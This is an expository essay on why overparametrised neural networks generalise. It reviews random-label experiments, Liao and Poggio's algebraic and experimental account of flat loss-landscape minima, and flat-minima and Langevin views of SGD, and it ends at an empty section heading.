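# The loss landscape of overparametrised deep networks and why they generalise

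## The puzzle of overparametrised networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. An overparametrised network has more weights than it needs to match every example exactly, so infinitely many weight settings fit the training data equally well. Many of those settings predict badly on new data, but ordinary training tends to find ones that predict well. Researchers have argued for decades about why, with renewed interest since 2016.

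Some researchers think overparametrised networks generalise because of noise in the training procedure. Others credit gradient descent, the standard training method, for keeping the weights small. A third group suggests that most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well, and a fourth thinks established learning theory already explains why these networks generalise. Much of the dispute is about the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting a network's error on its training examples against all its weights.

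### Definitions

Let K be the number of weights in a network, w the full list of their values, and N the number of training examples. Each example pairs an input x (an image, say) with a correct answer y. A loss function ℓ scores the network's output f(x; w) against that answer, with zero for a perfect match. The empirical risk, or training loss, is the average score over the training examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

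What matters to anyone using the network is the expected risk, the average score over all the examples that the same source could produce:

R(w) = E[ℓ(f(x; w), y)]

Nobody can compute R(w) directly, so researchers estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is R(w) − L(w). A network generalises when it is accurate on new examples from the same source as its training data.

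To train a network, one computes the gradient ∇L(w), which lists the slope of the loss in each of the K directions, and takes a small step downhill. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all N examples and updates w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch B and updates w ← w − η∇L_B(w). Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, used batches of 100 from a set of 50,000 images, so one pass through the data gave 500 steps with estimated gradients, where the full-batch method would have given one step with the exact gradient. Their network had 188,810 weights, so it was overparametrised in the sense that K > N.

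The Hessian is the K-by-K matrix of second derivatives of the loss, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the landscape along K perpendicular directions. At a minimum, the loss rises steeply along directions with large positive eigenvalues and is flat, at least to second order, along directions with zero eigenvalues. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are large and most are near zero, according to a review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

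### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a network with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = abx. If its only training example is x = 1, y = 1, the squared-error training loss is L(a, b) = (ab − 1)². The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−4, −¼). These solutions form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

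The second derivatives are 2b² for a, 2a² for b, and 4ab − 2 for the mixed term. On the curve ab = 1 the mixed term equals 2, so the Hessian has rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²). Its determinant is 4a²b² − 4 = 0, which forces one eigenvalue to be 0. The other must equal the sum of the diagonal, 2(a² + b²). The zero belongs to the direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve, and the positive eigenvalue belongs to (b, a), which cuts straight across it. Two weights, one equation, one free direction. (The gradient also vanishes at the origin, but there the loss is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the origin is a saddle and not a minimum.)

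The curvature across the valley varies along its length. It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function, f(x) = x. For any loss that depends only on the product of two weights a and b, the curvature at a minimum is proportional to a² + b² (*Product-Stability*, 2026), so it grows without limit along the valley. This is a reason to be cautious about using flatness to predict generalisation.

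This network is too simple in one respect, because all its minima compute the same function and so none of them can predict badly. That changes if the network takes two inputs, computes ax₁ + bx₂, and is trained on the single example (1, 1) with answer 1. Any pair with a + b = 1 then has zero loss, including (½, ½) and (100, −99), but at the input (1, 0) the first pair gives ½ and the second gives 100. The training loss does not distinguish the two pairs, and neither does its Hessian, whose eigenvalues are 0 and 4 at every solution. Real networks have the same problem, with many thousands of free directions instead of one.

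### The classical expectation

Statistical learning theory starts from the flexibility of a family of models. The best-known measure of this flexibility, the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can split into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. For a family with VC dimension d trained on N examples, the standard theorem guarantees that the gap between training error and error on new data will very probably stay below roughly √(d/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. Intuitively, a rigid family is unlikely to match N examples by luck, so a match is evidence of a real pattern, which it would not be if the family could match anything.

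The VC bound gives no useful guarantee for heavily overparametrised networks. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) places the VC dimension d between c·KD·log(K/D) and C·KD·log K, where K is the number of weights, D is the number of layers, and c and C are constants. Capacity therefore grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Suppose a network has 33 weights per training example and, generously, that d is no larger than K. The bound then limits the gap between the error rate on new data and the training error to about √33, or nearly 6, but the gap can never be more than 1 because no error rate exceeds 1.

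The theorem guarantees a small gap when d is small, but it does not predict a large gap when d is large. A companion result shows that some source of data will defeat the learner when N is well below d, but it does not imply that photographs are such a source. Most people nonetheless took the theory to predict failure. In the textbook account, set out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), more capacity reduces the error from too rigid a model and increases the error from fitting accidents of the sample. Error on new data should therefore trace a U as the model grows, though later work on "double descent" has added a second fall after the U. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) similarly contrast the capacity view, on which a network that can fit arbitrary labels should generalise poorly, with the finding that enlarging such networks tends to help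 in practice.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether real networks, trained in the usual way, ever use their full capacity. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane" and the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures. They then trained several ordinary networks on this data without changing any of the training settings. The networks still fit the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer, although the researchers had expected it to stall or at least slow down badly.

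The table gives their results without any explicit regularisation (the usual methods for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero). Inception and AlexNet are well-known image-recognition designs, used here in reduced versions. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
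|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the last column shows chance performance. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. When the researchers randomised a growing share of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%. The effect also held on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. There, a full-size Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning and scored 0.11% on the test set.

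A short theorem in the same paper shows why memorising is possible in principle. A two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d weights, where d is now the number of input values, can reproduce any set of outputs on N distinct points. The construction uses d weights to project the points onto a line, N more to place one bend just before each point, and the last N to set how much the slope changes at each bend. Along the line, each slope change sets the output at the next point without changing the outputs at earlier points. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

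The result rules out several possible explanations of generalisation. Capacity cannot explain it, because the same family of networks generalises when trained on true labels and fails to when trained on random ones. Rademacher complexity, a finer measure than the VC dimension, is by definition the ability of a family to fit random labels, and the experiment shows that it is close to its maximum. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes, does not depend on the labels and so is the same in both runs. Success at fitting the training data does not explain success at prediction either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that a proof that training converges may therefore provide no information about generalisation.

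The evidence on explicit regularisation is slightly less clear-cut. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% without them. On ImageNet, removing all explicit regularisation lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, though most of the drop came from no longer training on artificially varied copies of the images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but cannot be the fundamental reason networks generalise, since 59.80% is still about 600 times better than chance.

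The experiment is compatible with explanations that involve the data. For example, training may tend to find a simple function whenever one fits, but no simple function fits random labels, so it would not find one there. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they wrote that a measure that comes out the same on natural and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Architecture and optimiser may both matter, but neither can fully explain generalisation without reference to the data.

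The same capacity guarantees that bad solutions also exist for the true labels. If a network is trained on correctly labelled photographs mixed with an equal number of randomly labelled ones until it fits them all, its weights have zero loss on the correct half but predict much worse than the network with 85.75% test accuracy. Ordinary training on clean data could in principle end at such weights, but it doesn't.

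### Where the puzzle applies today

Image classifiers still fit the description, as do most kinds of network when data are scarce. Large language models mostly do not, at least in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), because they see many more tokens than they have weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models trained this way. The largest has 379 billion weights and saw 15.1 trillion tokens, about 40 per weight. A smaller one, with 34.8 billion weights, saw 21.9 trillion, about 630 per weight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a lower ratio of about 21 tokens per weight, with 33 trillion tokens for a model of 1.6 trillion weights. The opposite belief persists in research papers such as *Sparse Semantic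 Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which starts from the premise that language models have vastly more parameters than training tokens.

Large language models have too few weights to memorise all their pretraining data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that a language model can store about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure holds at the scale of the largest K2-Horizon model, that model can store less than a tenth of a bit per token of its pretraining data. Zero loss is also impossible because even a perfect model cannot fully predict the next word of a text.

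Whether a language model is overparametrised depends on what one takes as a training example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use about twenty training tokens per weight, the best split between model size and data for a fixed computing budget. They also point out that the tokens within a document are not independent, and that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Counted by documents, these models are overparametrised. Even so, the generalisation gap is tiny as long as a model sees each text only about once, so there is much less to explain.

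Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on a fixed 200 million tokens. With the usual recipes, adding weights and extra passes through the data eventually led to overfitting, much as the old U-shaped curve would suggest. When they raised weight decay to thirty times the standard value, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Bigger networks therefore generalised better in these experiments only with strong weight decay, a form of explicit regularisation that Zhang's image classifiers could largely do without.

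## Liao and Poggio's account of the landscape

An overparametrised network has infinitely many zero-loss solutions, but this doesn't determine how much of weight space they occupy, what shape they form or what the loss looks like around them. Tomaso Poggio and Qianli Liao, of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, gave an early general answer in *Theory II* (2017), which combined an algebraic argument that zero-loss solutions are numerous and flat with experiments on how training moves across the surface. Poggio's group had sketched the algebra a year earlier, at the end of *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), a review of which functions deep networks can represent. The account exists in several versions, including the *Theory of Deep Learning II* cited above. The journal version (Poggio and Liao, 2018) is more careful on several points.

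### From a network to a system of equations

A ReLU outputs max(z, 0), which is not a polynomial because it has a corner at z = 0. But over any bounded range of z, a polynomial P of high enough degree l can approximate it to within any chosen error ε. Poggio and Liao replace every ReLU with such a polynomial. The other operations in a simple network are addition and multiplication, so the output becomes a polynomial in the weights.

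Their example has four inputs and six weights. One unit combines the first two inputs, a second unit applies the same weights to the other two, and a third combines the results. To fit training example i exactly, the weights must satisfy

P(W₁·P(w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + w₃) + W₂·P(w₁xᵢ₃ + w₂xᵢ₄ + w₃) + W₃) = yᵢ

The x and y values are known, and the six w and W values are unknown. Each additional example adds an equation of the same form with different coefficients, so fitting N examples means solving N polynomial equations in K unknowns.

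Poggio and Liao give the degree of each equation as l^d, where d is the number of layers, because each layer multiplies the degree by l. This is the degree in the inputs. The degree in the weights is a little higher, since W₁ multiplies the inner polynomial before the outer one acts on it. With l = 2 and d = 2, for example, the expanded equation contains the term W₁²w₁⁴, which has degree 6, not 4. In general the degree in the weights is l + l² + … + l^d, which is always less than twice l^d, so correcting the error changes the numbers below but doesn't affect the argument.

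Bezout's theorem states that K polynomial equations in K unknowns have at most as many isolated solutions as the product of their degrees. Two ellipses, for example, each have degree 2 and can cross at no more than four points. If a network has exactly as many weights as examples, its N equations of degree l^d have at most (l^d)^N = l^(Nd) isolated solutions. For CIFAR-10, Poggio and Liao suggest that the number of real solutions might be as high as 2^(100,000), the square root of the bound for l = 2, d = 4 and N = 50,000.

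When K exceeds N, any solutions form a set of dimension at least K − N rather than isolated points, because weight space has K dimensions and each equation removes at most one of them. The network abx from the previous section has two weights, and with one example its solutions form the curve ab = 1. For Poggio and Liao's CIFAR-10 network, with 188,810 weights and 50,000 images, K − N is 138,810.

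The condition that solutions exist is a real restriction. Suppose abx has to fit a second example, x = 2 with y = 3. The equations are then ab = 1 and 2ab = 3, and subtracting twice the first from the second gives 0 = 1. Poggio and Liao cite Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, which states that polynomial equations have no common complex solution exactly when some combination of them reduces to 0 = 1 in this way. K − N is also only a minimum. If the second example is x = 2 with y = 2, then K − N is zero, but the whole curve ab = 1 fits both examples. Random equations would give exactly K − N with probability one, but a network's equations share a structure and are far from random.

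Poggio and Liao also expected the zero-loss set to split into Z separate pieces, where Z is Bezout's product of degrees. Bezout's theorem does not support this. Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018) observed in *The loss surface of deep linear networks* that when there are more unknowns than equations, the product is only an upper bound on the number of connected pieces. For example, a circle and the hyperbola ab = 1 both have degree 2, but the circle has one piece and the hyperbola has two. Later theorems determine the shape of the solution set more directly.

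### Real weights

Bezout's theorem and the dimension bound concern complex solutions, but a network's weights are real numbers. For example, a network with two hidden units that square their inputs computes f(x) = (ax)² + (bx)². Fitting one example with x = 1 and target y requires a² + b² = y. The complex solutions form a curve for every y, as the bound K − N = 1 requires. The real solutions form a circle if y = 1 and a single point if y = 0, and there are none if y = −1.

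*The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (2021) gives a condition under which the real solutions in a piece of the complex solution set carry the same geometric information as the complex ones. The piece must be the solution set of real equations and contain a real point at which it is smooth. The circle meets this condition because it is smooth at every point. When y = 0, the condition fails because the only real point is the origin, where two complex lines cross and the set is not smooth.

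There is also a way to reach the flatness claim with no complex numbers and no Bezout. Write fᵢ for the network's output on example i. Differentiating the squared-error loss twice gives the Hessian

H = (2/N) Σᵢ [∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ]

At a zero-loss solution every fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so the second term disappears. H is then a sum of N matrices of rank one, so it has rank at most N and at least K − N zero eigenvalues. If the N gradients ∇fᵢ are also linearly independent, the implicit function theorem implies that the nearby real solutions form a smooth surface of dimension exactly K − N. This also holds for ReLU networks, away from the corners. On the circle, the single gradient (2a, 2b) is never zero, so the solutions form a curve. At the origin the gradient is zero, so the theorem does not apply. The Hessian there has two zero eigenvalues even though the loss rises in every direction, so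 zero curvature does not by itself imply a valley.

Poggio and Liao's estimate of the number of solutions is less well supported than their claim about the solutions' dimension. To pass from complex to real solutions, they relied on an estimate by Michael Shub and Stephen Smale, l^(Nd/2), the square root of the Bezout bound. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) states the exact result behind this estimate, that the square root is the expected number of real solutions for one family of random Gaussian equations. Network equations do not come from that family, and in the small cases where researchers have counted the solutions, the square root is far too high.

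Bharadwaj and Hoşten (2023), in *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, counted critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, for networks without activation functions. Such a network computes a linear function of its inputs, but its loss is still a polynomial in the weights, so Bezout's theorem applies exactly. They looked for all the critical points after adding a small penalty on the weights, which breaks up flat families of them into isolated points. Their networks had one or two hidden layers and one or two training examples, and they solved each network's equations for 100 random choices of data and penalty. The table gives four of the cases with one hidden layer and one example.

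| Weights | Bezout bound | Square root of the bound | Complex solutions | Most real solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 81 | 33 | 9 |
| 14 | 4,782,969 | 2,187 | 73 | 9 |
| 18 | 387,420,489 | 19,683 | 73 | 15 |

With 18 weights, the square root of the bound is more than a thousand times the actual count. Bharadwaj and Hoşten attribute the gap between the bound and the count to the equations being very sparse and structured. The equations for zero loss are also sparse and structured, though Bharadwaj and Hoşten counted critical points, not zero-loss solutions. I would not rely on the figure of 2^(100,000).

 

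The number matters much less than whether any such surface exists, since a single surface of dimension 138,810 already holds infinitely many solutions. Mehta and colleagues called the assumption that zero-error minima exist "very strong". This is true of the linear networks they studied, which can only fit data that lie on a linear function. ReLU networks are more flexible, and the 2N + d construction in the previous section fits any labels perfectly. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) gives further explicit solutions and shows that they are degenerate, because many of the weights can take arbitrary values. One of its constructions needs more values per input than there are training examples, so it does not apply to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each.

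Replacing ReLUs with polynomials also leaves a gap in the argument, because a close approximation to a function need not have a similar set of zeros. For a single ReLU with one weight w, input 1 and target 0, every w ≤ 0 solves max(w, 0) = 0, but a non-constant polynomial of degree l has at most l zeros, however small the approximation error ε is. In 2018 Poggio and Liao conceded that the approximation argument is only qualitative. They restricted the rigorous claim to networks whose activation is itself a polynomial, and reported that such networks train and predict much like ReLU networks as long as the polynomial is accurate near zero.

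### One equation per example

The equation count is based on one output per example, but a CIFAR-10 network produces ten, one score per class. To match ten target values on each of 50,000 images, the network in the experiments would have to satisfy 500,000 equations with 188,810 weights, so by this stricter count it is not overparametrised. The bound K − N is then negative and guarantees nothing. The Hessian argument also fails, because a rank of at most 500,000 does not restrict a matrix with 188,810 rows.

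Larger networks pass the stricter test. Poggio and Liao also describe CIFAR as a problem with about a million weights and 60,000 equations, which matches the number of training and test images combined. A million weights would still outnumber 600,000 equations, or ten per image, as would the 1,649,402 weights of the small Inception network in the random-label experiment.

The experiments did not require an exact match. Poggio and Liao trained with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. To classify every image correctly, the network only needs the correct score to exceed the nine others, which is a set of 450,000 strict inequalities. If weights satisfy strict inequalities, so do all weights close enough to them. Any network that classifies the whole training set correctly therefore sits inside a region, extending in all 188,810 directions,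 where every classification stays correct. Poggio and Liao make the same point when they note that zero classification error implies a margin. But this kind of flatness does not depend on K and N, since even a line that separates two points on a page has it.

Liao and Poggio argued in 2018 that the analysis of exact fitting still gives a lower bound on the number of classification solutions. This is true because weights that reproduce the target scores also classify correctly, but the bound is zero if there are no exact solutions. Cross-entropy also never reaches zero at finite weights. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), which Poggio and Liao wrote with Andrzej Banburski, points out that the global minima of the closely related exponential loss are at infinite weight size.

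Batch normalisation, which the network used between its hidden layers, is another mismatch. It subtracts the mean of each unit's input over the batch and divides by the standard deviation, and this division is not a polynomial operation. It also adds flat directions, because multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same positive number leaves the normalised result unchanged, whatever the number of examples.

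### Minima with non-zero loss

Poggio and Liao held that SGD finds global minima because these are flatter than the bad local ones, so they had to show not only that global minima are flat but also that bad local minima are less degenerate. They argued the second point by again counting equations and weights. The gradient vanishes at any minimum, which gives K equations in K weights, and a typical system of that size has isolated solutions.

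This argument cannot be right as it stands, because the zero-loss solutions satisfy the same K equations and form a set of dimension K − N. The Hessian formula gives a better reason. At a minimum where some errors fᵢ − yᵢ are nonzero, the second term remains and can add curvature in directions that the first term leaves flat, though it need not do so in all of them.

Symmetry can also make critical points degenerate. In a linear network, one can multiply a layer's weights by an invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse without changing the function. Mehta and colleagues show that, without a penalty on the weights, any critical point with a non-zero weight matrix therefore belongs to a flat family. In one of their examples, a network with four weights and a single hidden unit cannot fit its five training examples, which have two outputs each. Its critical points are an isolated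 saddle at the origin, a curve of saddles and a curve of minima. The minima are degenerate even though their loss is non-zero.

ReLU networks have a similar symmetry, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. They can also have bad minima that are extremely flat. If every unit in some hidden layer outputs zero on all the training examples, small changes to the weights feeding that layer have no effect on the loss.

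The claim about degenerate minima weakened from version to version. Poggio and Liao's 2017 memo has a corollary in which non-zero minima have a higher dimension than zero-error minima, but also a proposition that the zero-error minima are highly degenerate "unlike the local non-zero minima". The corollary looks like a slip and does not appear in the 2018 article, where the proposition describes local minima as "usually not degenerate". By 2019, in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, the contrast had become Conjecture 1, that the other critical points are also degenerate, but on a set of much lower dimension. This claim is more plausible, but the paper does not prove it.

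### The CIFAR-10 experiments

In the experimental half of the work, Liao and Poggio examined the loss surface away from the global minima. They used a six-layer convolutional network, counting the input as a layer, with 3 by 3 filters that move two pixels at a time and no pooling. They trained it on the same 50,000 images throughout, without the usual random cropping and flipping, so that the loss surface stayed fixed.

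Liao and Poggio used multidimensional scaling to draw training paths through the high-dimensional weight space. They saved the weights at many moments during training, measured how much each pair of snapshots differed in direction (one minus the cosine of the angle between them), and placed the snapshots on a plane so that the distances matched those differences as closely as possible. They did this one layer at a time and found similar pictures for each layer. These maps show which networks are close together, but they lose much of the geometry by reducing it to two dimensions, so the tests that compare losses directly are stronger evidence.

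The first set of runs used SGD. Liao and Poggio split training into twelve stages and launched eight parallel runs of ten epochs (passes through the data) in each stage. Four runs started from the network from the previous stage, and four started from the same network with random noise added to its weights, scaled to 1% of each layer's standard deviation. Almost every run ended with slightly different weights, even when the starting weights were identical. Later stages changed the weights much less than early ones.

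Poggio and Liao next used full-batch gradient descent, because it follows the exact training loss and has no noise to help it escape a bad minimum. They created branches from the main run at epochs 0, 10, 50 and 200 by adding noise equal to a quarter, half or all of the standard deviation of each layer's weights, then continued training. At each epoch they averaged the weights of a branch with those of the main run and measured the training error of the averaged network. Later branches stayed closer to the main run. The averaged network had about the same error as the two it came from when they were close together, but higher error when they were far apart because the branch had split very early or received heavy noise.

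With a small enough step size and enough time, full-batch descent always reached zero classification error and negligible cross-entropy loss on the training set. Its test error was about 40%, against 32% for SGD. Both are poor by the standards of the time, since the small Inception network in the random-label experiment had a test error of about 14% without regularisation. The network tested here was therefore small and plain, rather than typical of good networks.

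Bad local minima probably did not obstruct these runs, but they may still exist elsewhere on the surface, since training from ordinary starting points samples only a tiny part of it. Mehta and colleagues found local minima that are not global in small linear networks with a weight penalty.

In a third group of tests, Poggio and Liao looked more closely at particular points, taking the network after 5 epochs of SGD, after 30, and after 60 followed by 400 epochs of full-batch descent. They added noise to each network, equal to a tenth of each layer's standard deviation, retrained it with full-batch descent (for 200 epochs in the first case), and repeated the procedure four times. The four copies of a network drifted apart and made partly different mistakes, though they still resembled one another. Averaging two copies sometimes gave a slightly lower error than either, but not when the noise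 was very large.

Liao and Poggio also added much smaller noise, 1% of the average weight size, to the network with zero training error. The training error stayed at zero immediately after the noise and through 400 more epochs, while the four copies settled at different weights. This is the most direct evidence in the work for a flat floor, but it concerns classification error, and the inequality argument predicts the same result for any correct classifier with a margin. It cannot show that the floor has the K − N dimensions predicted by the algebra.

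### Basins, simple or fractal

From these results, Liao and Poggio proposed a simple model in which the landscape is a collection of basins, each with a flat floor of global minima. Small noise leaves a network in its basin, and retraining returns it to a different point on the same floor, while large noise moves it to another basin. Averaging the weights of two networks from the same basin gives a network with similar error, but averaging across basins gives a worse one. The basin walls may be slightly rugged, which would explain why almost any disturbance changes the path of descent, but descent meets no local minima on the way down.

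The model also explains why random noise almost never improves a network. Poggio and Liao define a high-dimensional basin as a region whose volume shrinks as the loss falls, and with many dimensions it shrinks fast. If a lower level of the basin is only 1% narrower in each of 188,810 directions, it has about 10^(−824) of the volume of the level above. This overstates the shrinkage because flat directions don't narrow, but if only 50,000 directions narrow by 1%, the fraction is still about 10^(−218). A random step has no realistic chance of landing in the lower level, whereas the gradient points towards it.

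Liao and Poggio also considered a "basin-fractal" model, in which each basin contains smaller basins, which contain still smaller ones. It predicts walls of higher error between networks inside the same basin, at every level of loss. They found walls only between networks that had separated early in training or after very heavy noise, which in the simple model lie in different basins. They preferred the simple model as a first approximation, although they found the fractal one elegant and allowed that walls near the floor might be too low to notice.

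The evidence that the basins are separate is weaker than the evidence that their floors are flat. Higher error halfway along the straight line between two networks shows that this line crosses a ridge, but a curved path may go around it. In a space of 188,810 dimensions, a ridge on one line is little evidence that other paths are blocked. Liao and Poggio thought the model so simple that it was "hard to believe" it fully described the real surface.

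### Implications for generalisation

Poggio and Liao stated that they were leaving generalisation to a third paper, but they did run one test of it. They widened the network to as many as about 60 weights per training example and repeated this with different amounts of training data. The extra weights did not reduce accuracy on held-out images in any of these experiments. This is the same puzzle as in the previous section, in a different network. The result is consistent with the landscape theory but does not follow from it.

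Liao and Poggio's count of equations and unknowns is the same for solutions that generalise and solutions that do not. The labels appear in the zero-loss equations only as the constants yᵢ on the right-hand side, so replacing them all with random labels leaves the number of equations, their degrees and the number of unknowns unchanged. Bezout's bound and the dimension K − N therefore stay the same too. A network that fits random labels has the same guaranteed number of flat directions as one that fits true labels, yet it predicts at chance. Within a single problem, the guaranteed number is also the same for a solution that classifies new photographs well and one that misclassifies most of them.

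Liao and Poggio mapped the SGD trajectories of networks trained on random labels and saw no qualitative difference from the maps for true labels. They took this as a sign that their picture of the landscape did not depend on the labels. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it also means that the picture cannot explain why training on true labels leads to good predictions and training on random labels does not.

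Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018) did find a difference using a finer measurement. In *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, they started from a trained network and moved the weights in a random direction until the training loss had changed by 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 17.0 with true labels and 5.7 with random ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the distances were 45.4 and 6.9. So the floors may have the same guaranteed dimension while the low region around them is much wider for true labels. These figures are only suggestive, however, because distance in weight space depends on how large the weights are, and the two-weight network showed that curvature can change a great deal while the function stays the same.

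The 8-point gap in test error between SGD and full-batch descent supports the same conclusion. Both methods reached zero training error on the same images with the same network, so the gap must come from where each one stopped, either at different points in the same region of zero training error or in different regions. Poggio and Liao proposed that the noise in SGD acts like heat and pushes the weights towards the largest flat regions.

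## The view that noisy training settles in large flat regions

If the noise in SGD acts like heat, a formula from physics describes where the weights end up. The formula can explain generalisation only if noisy training ends in flat regions of the loss landscape and networks in those regions predict well. Researchers argued for the second claim two decades before anyone applied the formula to deep networks.

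### Flat minima take fewer bits to describe

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, asked how precisely one has to specify a network's weights. They drew a box around a given weight setting, with one side per weight, inside which the network's outputs stay almost the same. Each weight can be encoded by repeatedly halving the interval of allowed values, writing 0 or 1 for the half that contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. If the allowed interval has length 2, a weight takes about 10 bits when its side of the box has length 0.002, but only about 2 bits when the side has length 0.5. The total number of bits is, up to a constant, minus the base-2 logarithm of the box's volume, so doubling every side saves one bit per weight.

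A network that fits the training data and has a short description can be expected to predict well, because few networks have short descriptions. A network that gets 10% of new examples wrong has a chance of 0.9^1000, about 2 in 10^46, of classifying 1,000 random training examples correctly. At most 2^100 networks, about 10^30, have a 100-bit description, so the chance that any network among them with that error rate fits all the examples is at most about 2 in 10^16. The argument only works if the code for describing networks is fixed before anyone looks at the data, since otherwise any network could be given a short description.

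Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a training method, flat minimum search, which adds a penalty for small boxes to the training loss. One of their tests used 200 noisy points in the plane, where the best possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that. Ten trained with flat minimum search from the same starting weights were 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. This is good evidence that flatness helps when training explicitly optimises for it, but ordinary SGD has no such penalty.

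### From SGD to the Langevin equation

Zhang and colleagues tried to supply the missing step in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, which I'll call Theory IIb. They wrote the SGD update as

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + ξ)

where ξ is the difference between the gradient from the random batch and the exact gradient. On average ξ is zero. Each batch adds up many randomly chosen examples, so ξ should be roughly Gaussian, and their histograms of gradient components in a nearly trained network look that way.

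Physicists use a similar equation, the Langevin equation, for a particle that slides down a surface U while random collisions jostle it. In small steps of size η it reads

w ← w − η∇U(w) + √(2Tη) g

where T is the temperature and g is a fresh Gaussian vector with the same strength in every direction. If each component of ξ has variance σ², the two updates match when U is the training loss and T = ησ²/2. Since σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, the temperature is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

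The long-run distribution follows from balancing two flows. Let p(w) be the probability density of the particle's position. The slope carries probability downhill at a rate −p∇U, and the jostling spreads it from crowded places to empty ones at a rate −T∇p. When the two cancel everywhere, ∇log p = −∇U/T, so

p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

This is the Boltzmann distribution. It exists only if the total over all weights is finite, which fails if the loss has a flat floor that extends forever. Theory IIb deals with this by putting the weights on a torus, where a weight leaving one end of its range re-enters at the other, and reports that this made essentially no difference in simulations.

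The time the particle spends in a basin is proportional to the integral of exp(−U/T) over that basin. Suppose two basins have the same depth and shape, but one is twice as wide in each of d directions. Substituting w = 2v in the integral for the wide basin gives 2^d times the integral for the narrow one, so the particle spends 2^d times as long in the wide basin, at any temperature. With d = 5 the ratio is 32 to 1, and with d = 100 it is about 10^30 to 1. Zhang and colleagues simulated this case in one to five dimensions and found that the weights concentrated in the wide basin, as predicted. The factor of 2^d restates the description-length argument, since the wide basin takes d fewer bits to describe.

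Volume can also outweigh depth. If the floor of the wide basin is higher by Δ, its share falls by a factor of exp(−Δ/T), and the two basins have equal shares when Δ = Td·ln 2. For d = 50,000 that is almost 35,000 times the temperature, so a Langevin particle could easily spend more time in a wide basin with a worse fit. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that deeper basins are also broader. The problem doesn't arise between two zero-loss solutions.

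### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

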